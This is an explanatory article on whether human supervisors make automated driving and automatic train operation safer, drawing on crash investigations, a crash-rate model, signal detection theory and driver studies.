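# Do human operators make automated driving and automatic train operation safer?

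## What does the human supervisor of an automated car or train have to do?

Automated driving and automatic train operation give a machine continuous control of a vehicle. The system steers a car and sets its speed, or makes a train accelerate, brake and stop at stations. Most cars with such a system, and many of the trains, still have a supervising operator, who watches the system drive and is responsible for stepping in when it fails. Carmakers, railways and regulators count the operator as a safeguard, but human factors psychologists, who study how people work with machines, have doubted for decades that anyone can do the job well.

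On the night of February 24, 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was traveling east on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, at 74.7 mph (120 km/h). BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system, was steering and holding the speed. A Honda CR-V was stopped in the same lane. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), gives the line of sight as 1,300 feet (about 400 meters), or roughly 12 seconds at that speed. Neither the Ford's driver nor the car braked or steered to avoid the Honda, and the collision killed the Honda's driver.

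To prevent the crash, the Ford's driver had to perceive the hazard, judge that the system would not deal with it, choose between braking and changing lanes, and act in time. Perceiving the hazard meant watching the road long enough to see that the Honda's outline was growing and infer that the car was stationary, but he had been checking the console for directions to a charging station, and his last look ahead lasted 0.2 seconds. Judging what the system would do was also hard, because the owner's manual did not specifically mention that the Ford's cruise control does not slow for stationary vehicles above 65 mph. Ford designed it this way because it worried about cars braking for misread signs and bridges. A car braking hard on a dry road, at about 7 m/s², needs around 80 meters to stop from the Ford's speed, so if he chose to brake, he had to complete the first three steps within about nine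 seconds.

On February 18, 2023, a Northern line train on the London Underground stopped at Archway station. On that line, the system drives the train between stations, while the train operator (the Underground's name for the driver) works the doors, checks the platform on a small monitor and presses the buttons that start the train. A closing door caught the coat of a 101-year-old passenger. The "doors closed" light in the cab still came on, because the door circuit detects only objects at least 11 mm thick and the coat had evidently compressed to less than that. According to *Trap and drag accidents at Archway and Chalk Farm stations* (2024), by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, the operator had seen the door catch the passenger but thought the passenger had pulled free, and believed the light would stay off if anything remained in the doors. About four seconds after the train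 set off, the operator saw on the monitor that something was wrong and made an emergency stop, after about 20 meters. The passenger was seriously injured.

The operator at Archway had to take the same steps, but the error came at a different point. The operator was looking and saw the people, but missed the coat and then misjudged what the light meant. Once the train moved, the operator took four seconds to perceive the problem, decide and act, so the human check worked, but too late to prevent the injury. The automatic driving was not at fault. The operator was doing a task that the automation leaves to people, and was relying on a machine's indication to do it.

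### Who watches and who acts

A supervising operator's duties depend on how much the system does. Driving automation is usually classified using *J3016* (2021), a standard from the engineering body SAE International that defines levels from 0 to 5. Railways use grades of automation, GoA0 to GoA4, which *Investigating Human Error Within GoA-2 Metro Lines* (Hunter and McDermid, 2022) describes by what the driver still has to do. Driving levels 2 to 4 and all the rail grades are relevant here.

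| Level or grade | Who drives | Who watches | Who acts when something goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2, partial automation | System steers and controls speed | Driver, at all times | Driver, often without warning |
| Level 3, conditional automation | System, under set conditions | System; the driver may look away | Driver, when the system asks |
| Level 4, driverless operation | System, within a defined area or set of conditions | System | System |
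| GoA0 | Driver, by sight | Driver | Driver |
| GoA1 | Driver | Driver, with a machine checking speed and signals | Driver; the machine brakes if the driver errs |
| GoA2 | System, between stations | Driver in the cab, with the same machine check | Driver; the machine brakes for speed and signals |
| GoA3 | System | System; an attendant on board looks after doors and passengers | System, then the attendant or remote staff |
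| GoA4 | System | System and control-center staff | System and remote staff |

BlueCruise is a Level 2 system, even when the driver's hands are off the wheel. A Level 2 driver has to notice objects and events on the road as well as faults in the automation, including silent failures, which come without warning. At Level 3, the system does this monitoring and issues a takeover request, a signal for the human to resume control. SAE International also expects the Level 3 driver to respond to evident vehicle failures, whether or not the system has issued a request. At Level 4, the car must be able to bring itself to a safe state, and everyone inside is a passenger, including anyone in the driver's seat.

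SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the public summary of the same standard, ties each level to the role a person is meant to play under the system's design. A driver who doesn't watch the road is still, by definition, the driver. "Level 2" on a data sheet therefore means that the system's design assumes someone will watch the road, not that anyone does, and safety depends on how far that assumption holds.

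The assumption applies to many cars. China's industry ministry put the share of passenger vehicles with Level 2 systems at 70.5 percent in July 2026, as Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* (2026) reported. Level 3 systems, which would not require the driver to watch constantly, have lost ground among the German carmakers that pioneered them. According to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), BMW has dropped its Level 3 system from the revised 7 Series, and Mercedes-Benz is expected to do the same with the S-Class and EQS. The reasons include cost, weak demand and liability, which falls on the manufacturer while a Level 3 system is driving but stays with the driver at Level 2.

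Rail's grades of automation (GoA) and the levels of driving automation give people similar roles only at GoA2 and Level 2, where the driver sits in front and watches a system drive. A GoA3 attendant may be elsewhere on the train helping a passenger, a role with no equivalent at Level 3.

### Protection and operation

GoA1 adds automatic train protection (ATP) to GoA0. ATP supervises the driver by comparing the train's speed with the permitted speed, and its position with the movement authority, the stretch of track the train has permission to enter. If the driver exceeds either, ATP brakes. GoA2 adds automatic train operation (ATO), which accelerates, brakes and stops the train while the driver supervises the system.

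The first arrangement gives the person and the computer work that suits each of them. A computer can easily compare two numbers several times a second, all day, to catch a rare error. The second arrangement instead has the person watch for rare errors.

GoA2 trains have both automatic operation and automatic protection. If automatic operation runs the train too fast, protection should intervene before the driver does. *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026), a study for the European rail research program, reports that the emergency brake also comes on if the driver does not take over when the system fails or the train enters a zone where automatic operation must end. The driver mostly has to deal with things neither system senses, such as a tree across the line or a coat caught in a door.

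The closest equivalent to train protection in a car is automatic emergency braking. SAE International does not count it as driving automation because it intervenes only momentarily, after which the driver carries on. It also provides weaker protection. Train protection receives its limits from the signaling system, whereas emergency braking relies on radar and camera data to distinguish a stopped vehicle from an overpass. Emergency braking was switched on in the San Antonio Ford but did not detect a hazard. Ford told NTSB that it would not expect current systems to identify a stationary target with enough confidence to respond in conditions like those. A Level 2 driver therefore has to catch some errors that a second machine would catch on a railway.

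### Why the track changes the task

Hunter and McDermid point out that a train's surroundings are far easier to account for than a car's, because the train follows a set path and other trains keep to a plan. A car driver shares the road with people who may act unpredictably at any moment, while a train driver cannot steer around obstacles but seldom meets them.

Braking distance matters just as much. A vehicle with speed *v* and deceleration *a* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop. Steel wheels grip steel rails poorly, so a passenger train can brake at perhaps 1 m/s², compared with 7 m/s² for a car. From 120 km/h, the car stops in about 80 meters and the train in about 560. If a train driver first sees a fallen tree 300 meters ahead and brakes instantly, the train still hits it at about 80 km/h. Because trains take so long to stop, railways use signals to warn drivers of other trains too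 far away to see. The long braking distance also limits how much even an alert driver can add to safety on a fast line. The driver's observation is more useful at platforms, at low speeds, and after an incident, when the driver can radio the traffic controller to stop other trains.

The timing of the work also differs. An Underground train operator has almost nothing to do between stations, then must pay close attention for perhaps twenty seconds at a busy platform. RAIB identifies switching between those two states as a difficulty in its own right. A Level 2 driver can't predict when they will need to act, which may be in the next three seconds or not at all this year.

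### Reasons to expect trouble

Doubts about human monitors date back to the Second World War, when the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators searching for submarines missed echoes as their watch went on. The psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer move around a blank dial in regular steps and report the occasional double step. They caught fewer double steps as the two-hour session went on, with much of the decline in the first half hour. This decline in detecting rare events the longer a person watches for them is called the vigilance decrement.

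Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, concluded from such studies that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. She wrote that monitoring for unlikely faults is therefore "humanly impossible" and that alarms must do it. A decline in detection over time does not justify so strong a conclusion, because someone who misses more signals in the second half hour still catches many. A road also gives people more to look at than a blank dial, though this is perhaps less true of a tunnel. Even during a short watch, people may miss hazards because they are rare. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in an experiment that NTSB cites, showed people brief clips of driving scenes, only 1 percent of which contained a hazard, and viewers missed sudden, obvious hazards in 57 percent of trials.

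Automation complacency is the tendency to check a system less because it has usually worked. NTSB attributed the San Antonio driver's inattention to it. The gaze record shows where he was looking, but his reason for looking there is an inference, and drivers with no automation look at consoles too. In a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens (2007), also cited by NTSB, people driving manually who glanced inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds took an average of 2 seconds to respond to a hazard and had more collisions than those who kept their glances short. One crash cannot show how much the automation contributed. In the Archway case, RAIB rated the influence of automatic operation on the operator as "possible", the weaker of its two hedges. It refused to treat withdrawn attention as a personal failing, since people naturally pay less attention when a task gives them nothing to do.

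A supervisor who notices a problem also needs situation awareness, which means knowing what is around you, what it means and what is about to happen. A person who is driving builds this awareness by driving, but one who has been watching, or not watching, may be "out of the loop", nominally in charge but without an up-to-date understanding of the situation to act on. Bainbridge's evidence came from industrial plants, where operators would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, whereas a driver answering a takeover request has seconds.

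She argues that designers who regard people as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the remaining tasks, chiefly watching for faults and taking over in a crisis. Automation therefore leaves people the task they do worst, and they must step in when things are already going wrong, with skills that may have faded from disuse. Ironically, the operator must check the work of a machine that was installed because it did the job better than the operator.

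Bainbridge also sorted failures by how fast they develop. If stopping is simple and has only minor consequences, the system should stop itself. If a failure unfolds within seconds, the response must be automatic, and if no automatic response is available and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the process should not be built. Trains are often in the first category, since signals keep other trains away from a stopped one. A car on a highway can easily be in the second, and stopping in its lane is not safe, as the crash involving the stopped Honda in San Antonio showed.

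Her paper is a short argument based on other people's studies, mostly of process plants and some of aviation, and it has critics. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) objects that the field of human factors treats human variability as a liability to control, when it is an asset without which few of the field's own remedies would work. Both cases give this objection some support. Another driver swerved around the same stopped Honda moments before the Ford arrived, and a person stopped the train at Archway.

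For automated trains, much of the argument still rests on prediction. Dressler and colleagues list loss of vigilance, over-reliance and loss of skill among the risks of moving from GoA1 to GoA2, but they derived their list of driver errors from task analysis and earlier literature, and they call for checks against real operations.

These ideas lead to different predictions. If the vigilance decrement is the main problem, operators should miss more failures the longer they have been watching, even when the system fails often. If complacency is the main problem, they should miss more as the system becomes more reliable. If the problem is being out of the loop, they should notice the hazard but respond late or wrongly. And if human adaptability is as valuable as its defenders think, operators should catch a good share of the failures that designers did not foresee.

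## How can one tell whether the supervisor makes the system safer?

These predictions are about how operators fail. Whether an operator makes a vehicle safer is a separate question, and the answer depends on the alternative. For a driver deciding whether to switch on a Level 2 system, the alternative is driving manually. For a robotaxi company deciding whether to remove its employee from the driver's seat, it is the same automation running alone. For a railway choosing between GoA1 and GoA2, it is GoA1, in which a person drives with a machine as backup. The road equivalent is manual driving with automatic emergency braking and similar protection.

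A supervised system can be safer than one of these alternatives and less safe than another, and similar results occur with other kinds of automation. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled experiments from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone, by about half a standard deviation. But where experimenters had also tested the AI alone, the pairs did about a third of a standard deviation worse than whichever partner was better by itself. Only 171 of the 1,955 measurements allowed that second comparison, so most of the experimenters could not have noticed this. The gain over people alone was also larger where the AI was the stronger partner, which suggests that much of the gain came from the AI. The sizes of these effects don't carry over to driving, but it is easy to make the same mistake there by comparing supervised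 automation only with human drivers.

"Manual driving" also needs a definition. National crash rates include drunk and distracted drivers, so an automated vehicle that crashes at the average rate is "somewhere between drunk and sober" (Goodall, 2021). Supervised automation could crash less often than that average and still be worse than a sober, attentive driver.

### The supervised crash rate

Let *f* be the rate of situations in which the automation alone would crash, and *m* the share of those situations that the supervisor misses. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, multiply two such quantities to get the failures that get past a supervisor. A supervisor can also cause crashes, for example by braking hard for no reason in front of a truck. If *w* is the rate of those, then

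supervised crash rate = *f* × *m* + *w*

Without a supervisor, the rate is *f*. The supervisor therefore helps only if *w* is below *f* × (1 − *m*), the rate of crashes prevented. "Misses" include responses that are wrong or too late, like the emergency stop at Archway.

The numbers below are invented, and the rates are per million miles.

| Automation | *f* | *m* | *w* | Crashes prevented, *f* × (1 − *m*) | Supervised crash rate |
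|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 10 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 8 | 2.1 |
| Good | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Very good | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.19 |

Suppose also, again with invented numbers, that people driving manually crash once per million miles, or 0.5 times with protective automation. The supervisor of the poor automation prevents four crashes in five, but everyone would be safer if that person drove manually. The good automation with a supervisor crashes less often than either the automation alone or a manual driver, but more often than a manual driver with protective automation. The very good automation with a supervisor crashes less often than both kinds of human driving, but nearly twice as often as the same automation unsupervised.

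The supervised crash rate falls with each row of the table, even though by the last row the supervisor causes ten crashes for each one prevented. A manufacturer could therefore truthfully report fewer and fewer crashes in supervised cars even after the supervisors had stopped being useful.

Holding *w* at 0.1 is a simplification. A supervisor who rarely intervenes has few chances to cause a crash by intervening, so *w* would probably fall as well. In the last row, *w* would have to fall below 0.01 for the supervisor to make the system safer.

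Most Level 2 cars are very likely safer with a human supervisor than with the automation alone. The system in the San Antonio Ford, for example, would presumably crash before long if nobody watched it. The answer is less clear when the automation is good enough that a company might consider removing the person.

### Why better automation can mean more misses

In the table, *m* rises as *f* falls. Koopman and Osyk argue that this happens in practice because people's ability to handle failures depends on how often failures occur, so supervising gets harder as the automation matures.

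*Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence from a simulator study. Forty-five people each made five 25-minute city drives with a Level 2 system over 9 to 13 days. For 22 of them, the system handled everything. For the other 23, it reached a limit five times per drive and issued a takeover request with four seconds' notice. Late in the last drive, the system failed without warning for everyone, continuing past a 10 km/h sign toward a construction barrier in its lane. Drivers who were used to takeover requests reacted sooner. Of the 22 who had never had one, 19 intervened only after passing the sign or not at all. Eight of those got within 1.5 seconds of the barrier, and two hit it. Of the other 23, 15 intervened that late or not at all. Four of those got within 1.5 seconds of the barrier, and one hit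 it.

The difference in collisions, two against one, is too small to support a conclusion by itself. Nkusi and colleagues also ran the two groups as separate studies, months apart, and the drivers differed in other ways. For example, 64 percent of the first group had been in a simulator study before, against 35 percent of the second. The second group had also practiced answering requests rather than catching silent failures. Still, the result is what one would expect if drivers stay readier when they regularly have to respond to the system.

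People may miss hazards simply because they are rare, even when no one is trusting a machine. *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* (Song and Wolfe, 2024) added ratings of how dangerous each scene looked to the driving-clip experiments by Kosovicheva and colleagues. In most of the experiments, hazards appeared in either half of the clips or 4 percent of them, and viewers missed about twice as large a share when hazards were rare. The miss rate roughly doubled even in the most dangerous quarter of scenes. The effect was smaller when the experimenters stopped telling viewers after each clip whether they had been right. Drivers rarely get such clear feedback, so the doubling may overstate the problem on the road. But real hazards are much rarer than one in 25, and *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports that the effect tends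 to grow as hazards become rarer. Rarity also seems to make the vigilance decrement worse. *The Watching*, MITRE's review of vigilance research, lists improbable signals among those for which detection falls most over a watch.

A rising *m* does not necessarily make supervised driving more dangerous. If supervisors already miss half of all failures, that share can at most double, so automation that fails a tenth as often must reduce *f* × *m*. The risk of an increase in *f* × *m* is greatest when supervisors miss very few failures to begin with. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that they miss 5 percent of failures when *f* is 10 and 80 percent once *f* has dropped to 1. Then *f* × *m* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, so improving the automation has made the supervised car less safe.

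### Hits, misses and false alarms

Even an attentive supervisor can miss a failure. Psychologists analyze this kind of task with signal detection theory, which classifies each decision by whether there was a failure and whether the supervisor intervened.

| | The automation is failing | The automation is coping |
|---|---|---|
| **Supervisor intervenes** | Hit | False alarm |
| **Supervisor does nothing** | Miss | Correct rejection |

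The theory separates sensitivity, which is how well someone can tell the two columns apart, from response bias, which is how much evidence they want before acting. The usual measure of sensitivity is *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *H* is the hit rate, *F* is the false alarm rate, and *z* converts a rate into a distance along the normal curve.

A supervisor with a *d′* of 2 and no bias either way catches 84 percent of failures and intervenes needlessly in 16 percent of normal situations. If the same supervisor becomes more reluctant to act, needless interventions might drop to 2 percent, but the supervisor then catches only 50 percent of failures. Misses about triple, from 16 to 50 percent, even though the supervisor can tell a failure from a normal situation as well as before.

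Some reluctance to intervene is reasonable. If one situation in 10,000 is a real failure, a supervisor who intervenes in 2 percent of the others will intervene needlessly about 200 times for every failure. How reluctant a supervisor should be depends on the possible harm. Light braking is usually harmless, while swerving can kill someone, so a supervisor should need much less evidence to brake lightly than to swerve. In the formula, greater reluctance lowers *w* and raises *m*.

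*Effects of Supervisory Train Control Technology on Operator Attention* (Marinakos, Sheridan and Multer, 2005) reports a shift in bias during simulated train trips. Twelve people, mostly students, watched for motor and bearing faults, which occurred about twice per 45-minute trip. They caught 22 of 27 faults and raised five false alarms in the first 15 minutes, then caught 19 of 27 and raised none in the last 15. Their sensitivity hardly changed, but their bias shifted toward reporting no fault. The counts are small, but Song and Wolfe explain missed road hazards in a similar way. If they are right, a vigilance decrement can partly be a growing unwillingness to act on weak evidence. Bias can't explain every miss, since the driver in San Antonio was barely looking at the road.

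Machines also make both kinds of error, and people seem better at catching false alarms than misses. *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which 96 people monitored automated displays and overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. The same is plausible for cars. A driver feels the car brake for a bridge, but when the car fails to detect a stopped vehicle, nothing happens until it is nearly too late. If this result holds on the road, Ford's way of avoiding false braking at high speed replaced false alarms with misses, which drivers are more likely to overlook.

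Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock note in *Fuzzy signal detection theory* (2000) that the same measures apply to a person, a machine or both together. Researchers can therefore, in principle, compare all three on one scale. But standard signal detection theory requires each situation to be either a signal or not, which suits a broken motor better than a pedestrian who might step off the curb.

### When the machine and the person fail together

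The *m* in the formula is the share the supervisor misses among situations that defeat the automation. It is tempting to plug in the share that drivers miss in general, but this works only if the two fail independently. Suppose a driver misses 5 percent of all hazards, and the automation alone would crash once per million miles. Multiplying gives 0.05 crashes. But fog, glare and darkness can trouble cameras and eyes alike. If the driver misses 60 percent of the particular hazards that the automation misses, the answer is 0.6, twelve times as many. (These numbers are invented as well.)

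Engineers face the same problem with the parts of an automated system. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) uses a model in which the software that decides how to drive fails at least as often after a perception error as after a correct detection. There is no obvious reason to make a more optimistic assumption about a person and a machine that look at the same dark road.

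People can also fail together with a machine because they rely on it. The operator at Archway relied on the misleading "doors closed" light, so the human check was not independent of the machine's error.

The automation can instead fail in ways that a human easily catches. Almost any driver would recognize the mistake if a car braked for a misread sign, so *m* for that sort of error could be well below the driver's general miss rate. The kinds of failure that remain in the automation therefore matter as much as their number.

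### Simulators, instrumented cars and crash records

None of the usual methods measures *f*, *m* and *w* together under normal conditions. A simulator comes closest, since the experimenter decides when the automation fails and can give every participant the same failure. But failures have to be frequent for the experiment to be affordable. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) put a silent failure into every automated trial, each about 1.4 km long and lasting 103 seconds. On a real road, this would be more than one potential crash per mile. They also warned their 24 participants, all aged 23 to 36, that the system might cause collisions. This was reasonable for a study of how drivers experience control, but it means the participants' readiness can't be taken as typical.

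Frequent, expected failures probably make *m* look too low. The absence of danger could make it look too high, since a collision in the train simulator only cracked the simulated window and affected a small cash bonus. People also know they are in an experiment. In Nkusi and colleagues' trouble-free group, drivers' glances away from the road got longer with each drive until the last, when they got shorter again, perhaps because the drivers suspected something was coming. Simulators are therefore more useful for comparing conditions than for estimating how often a driver on the way to work would miss a failure.

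Naturalistic studies avoid this by recording people in ordinary driving, usually in their own cars. But the drivers choose when to use the system, which can bias comparisons of crash rates. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) uses data from one such study, mostly of Teslas. In that study, 93 percent of the miles driven with Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, were on roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more, against 30 percent of the other miles. In another dataset the paper uses, cars crashed about twice as often per mile off freeways as on them. Together, these figures imply that Autopilot miles would have a crash rate about 37 percent lower than other miles even if Autopilot had no effect. Drivers may also switch it off to change lanes or leave the freeway, when crashes are more likely. The opposite bias is also possible, if people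 turn the system on when they are tired or want to use their phones.

Serious crashes are also rare in naturalistic data. The second dataset covers 3,500 drivers and about 34 million miles, and its rate of airbag crashes implies only about nine such crashes. To compare drivers with and without automation, researchers often have to count something more common, such as long glances away from the road, and then argue that it predicts crashes.

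Crash statistics cover far more driving, but they also reflect differences among drivers and among cars. Drivers aged 16 to 24 crash nearly three times as often per mile as those aged 40 to 54. They make up 12 percent of licensed US drivers but under 1 percent of Tesla owners in a survey Goodall uses. Cars with Level 2 systems are also newer, so many have automated safety features that older cars lack. Adjusting for road type alone reduced one carmaker's claimed 43 percent advantage to 10 percent.

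The definition of a crash also varies. An estimated 15 percent of injury crashes and 24 percent of crashes with only property damage are never reported to the US police, while an automated vehicle's developer may have to report every scrape. Comparing those two records makes the automation look worse than it is. It looks better than it is if its maker counts only crashes severe enough to trigger airbags or other restraints and compares them with a broader category of human crashes. The results also depend on how one classifies a crash in which the driver grabbed the wheel just before impact. Tesla counts a crash against Autopilot if Autopilot was switched off less than five seconds before impact. Without a rule like this, the automation's failure would be counted as a manual crash when the driver took over too late to prevent it.

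Crash investigations give the best account of how a particular failure happened, sometimes down to where the driver was looking. But investigators see only the crashes in *f* × *m* and *w*, and dangerous situations that supervisors catch usually leave no record. The driver who swerved around the stopped Honda in San Antonio is on record only because the Ford hit the Honda moments later. A hundred crashes could therefore mean that supervisors missed all of a hundred dangerous situations or caught 99 percent of ten thousand.

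Companies testing automated vehicles record some of the errors that drivers catch as disengagements. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020), a thesis on automated vehicle design, treats disengagements as events that could have become accidents if no driver had been ready to respond. Some were false alarms, though, and the log alone doesn't show which interventions were necessary. To find out, someone has to work out, usually by simulation, what the car would have done if the driver had not intervened.

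## Do drivers catch hazards that the automation misses?

Experiments avoid the difficulty with disengagement logs, because researchers plan the failure and know what the car will hit if the driver does nothing. Some test silent failures. In others, the car issues a takeover request and the researchers time the driver's response.

### Silent failures

In the experiment by George and colleagues, the 24 drivers wore virtual-reality headsets and supervised a car on a two-lane country road. The car drove at a fixed 50 km/h and repeatedly pulled out to overtake slower vehicles when there was oncoming traffic. The drivers had no pedals, so they could only steer. In each of eight automated trials, the car headed for a motorcycle as though it had not detected it, and would have hit the motorcycle's side if the driver had not stepped in.

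The experiment compared two ways of sharing the steering wheel. Under haptic shared control, the driver and the automation both apply force to the wheel at the same time, so the driver can feel which way the automation is steering. Under traded control, the automation gives up control as soon as the driver turns the wheel with more than a slight force, and starts to take control back about a second after the driver relaxes.

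Drivers reacted about 1.3 standard deviations sooner under shared control. They also had more time left before they would have hit the motorcycle, but that difference was only about a third of a standard deviation. The way the researchers timed reactions may explain some of the gap between these two results. Under shared control, they recorded a reaction as soon as the driver's force opposed the automation's, and a driver who simply holds the wheel straight opposes it at once. The researchers didn't count crashes, so their results don't provide a value for *m*, the share of failures that supervisors miss.

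After each trial, the drivers rated how much control they felt they had. George and colleagues had expected quicker reactions to go with a stronger feeling of control, but found a weak link in the opposite direction, so a driver's feeling of control is poor evidence of readiness to act. One possible reason is that drivers who feel in control become complacent, but under shared control drivers both felt more in control and reacted faster. The researchers also suggest that an early reaction needs only a small correction, which may feel like less of an achievement than a late, large one.

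In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested 48 drivers in a simulated city where the automation failed six times without warning, for example when a pedestrian crossed against a red light or stepped out from behind a parked car. In the 218 events they analyzed, the drivers took over 186 times and did nothing 32 times, a miss rate of about 15 percent. Every driver had practiced on one such failure beforehand, and three of the four groups had a display showing what the car had detected, the path it intended to take, or both. Drivers with neither the practice nor a display would probably miss more.

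The experiment also didn't show whether takeovers would have prevented crashes, because the simulator paused as soon as the driver clearly braked or steered. On average, this happened only 1.1 seconds before the collision would have occurred. Drivers had about 0.6 seconds less left at night than by day, and a full second less if something had initially hidden the hazard. They were also more likely to miss the failure altogether in both cases, even though at night their arm and leg muscles were more often tensed for action. Darkness can make cameras less reliable too, so this is some direct evidence that *m* rises in conditions where the automation may also fail more often.

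### Forty minutes of watching

A short drive with several failures is weak evidence of how drivers perform on a long, uneventful one. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, had people monitor the road for hazards during 40 minutes of simulated automated driving. As time went on, the drivers detected fewer hazards and reacted more slowly to the ones they detected. They also found the task demanding and stressful, which suggests that they didn't miss hazards because they were taking it easy. Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving* (2018) reports that they detected 30 percent fewer hazards at the end than at the beginning. Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) describes a follow-up study in which monitoring again got worse with time.

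One would expect this if the vigilance decrement is a large part of the problem. However, people also tire when they drive manually, so the decline alone doesn't show that automation causes it. A later experiment by Greenlee and colleagues included manual driving. According to *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), overall hazard detection over 40 minutes did not differ significantly between manual and Level 2 driving, but performance declined more steeply at Level 2.

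The Level 2 drivers in that later experiment also raised more false alarms as the drive went on and became worse at telling hazardous events from harmless ones. In the simulated train trips by Marinakos and colleagues, people stopped raising false alarms and mostly became more reluctant to report a fault. These therefore seem to be different kinds of decline. A reluctant supervisor can catch some of the missed hazards by acting on weaker evidence, but someone who is losing the ability to tell hazards from harmless events could catch them that way only by making more needless interventions.

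### Seeing the object and hitting it anyway

In Greenlee's later experiment, drivers pressed a button on the steering wheel when they detected a hazard, which shows that they noticed it but not that they would have braked. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested the whole response, using a real Volvo on a test track near Gothenburg. The 106 drivers were all Volvo employees, but none worked on developing automated driving. They supervised the car for half an hour while it followed another car almost faultlessly. Then the car in front swerved out of the lane, revealing either a stationary inflatable car or a filled garbage bag.

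The test car braked by itself for the first 30 drivers, who had received only brief instructions. Only one had started to steer by then. Another was asleep, and 11 had at some point looked away from the road for more than eight seconds.

The car did nothing to avoid the object for the other 76 drivers. The researchers had told these drivers about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it, and reminders appeared whenever they looked away too long or too often. The reminders got them to watch the road, but 21 of the 76 (28 percent) still hit the object while looking at it.

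Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, reviewed the video of those 76 drives to time each driver's actions. The object first became visible as the car came over a crest, about 206 meters and roughly 11 seconds away. The car in front then hid it until it was about 60 meters, or three seconds, away.

| Drivers | Number | Hit the object |
|---|---|---|
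| Required to keep hands on the wheel | 30 | 9 |
| Not required to | 46 | 12 |
| Object was a car | 30 | 8 |
| Object was a garbage bag | 46 | 13 |
| Reported high trust that the car would cope | 46 | 21 |
| Reported medium or low trust | 30 | 0 |

Holding the wheel made no detectable difference to the number of crashes or how soon people steered, but drivers with high and low trust differed sharply. Both groups typically first showed surprise about seven and a half seconds before reaching the object, but the low-trust drivers typically began to steer 1.9 seconds before reaching it, and the high-trust drivers only 1.1 seconds before. Of the drivers who crashed, about a third never touched the wheel, about half never steered, and none braked.

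Afterwards, 95 percent of the drivers who had crashed said they had expected the car to act. One, who hit the garbage bag, had been about to steer but held back, believing the car would steer around it. Victor and colleagues call this an expectation mismatch, in which the driver sees the threat but wrongly predicts how the car will respond.

Expecting the car to brake could delay even a driver who is paying attention. As a car approaches a stationary object, the object appears to grow faster and faster. A person driving manually takes that growth as a reason to brake. A person who thinks the car will brake expects to see some growth first, because a car that is about to brake and a car that has detected nothing behave the same way until braking is due. When it becomes obvious that the car will not brake, the driver may have only a second left. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an earlier experiment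 that fits this account. When adaptive cruise control, which normally brakes for traffic ahead, failed to do so without warning, its users braked later than drivers using ordinary cruise control, which never brakes for traffic.

Warning the drivers in advance did not prevent the crashes. Sixteen of the 76 had only read a short manual, and five of them crashed. The other 60 had attended a classroom session that explained what the car could not handle, and 16 of them crashed, which is nearly the same proportion. Half an hour of watching the car drive itself well seems to have influenced the drivers more than the explanation did. The 16 who read the manual had even seen the system fail halfway through their drive, when the car drifted into the next lane and six of them did not stop it.

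Instructions may work better when they specify exactly when drivers need to be ready. DeGuzman (2019), in *Driver Gaze Behaviour*, trained 16 people to recognize the situations in which their simulated car would fail. As a predictable failure approached, they changed how they monitored, and they put their hands on the wheel and took over sooner than when the failure was unpredictable. Such training is of limited use to owners of Level 2 cars, because the owner's manual can't list every situation the car will mishandle.

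The Volvo results also leave some doubt about why drivers hit the object. The drivers rated their trust after the event, and someone who has just let a car run into something may explain it by saying they trusted the car. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the link between trust and crashing only as an association. Some drivers also pointed out that hitting the object was probably not dangerous in a controlled test. None of the 76 met the object, a garbage bag, while driving manually. Some might have hit it anyway with three seconds to react, but nobody knows how many.

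### The same glance, a later response

Lee and colleagues compared manual driving with supervising a hands-off Level 2 system. Each of their 48 drivers made four nine-minute city drives in the University of Leeds simulator, two in each condition. An eye tracker recorded when they first looked at each hazard. The drivers looked equally early in both conditions at the hazards that required action.

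But drivers acted later when supervising the automation than when driving manually. The delay was about 1.0 second for a pedestrian crossing from the left, 0.6 seconds for one crossing from the right, and 1.0 second for an oncoming car that turned across their path. At the drive's speed limit of 30 mph, a car covers 13 meters in a second. Drivers typically began to respond to the pedestrian from the left about 0.6 seconds before the situation became dangerous when driving manually, but about 0.4 seconds after when supervising.

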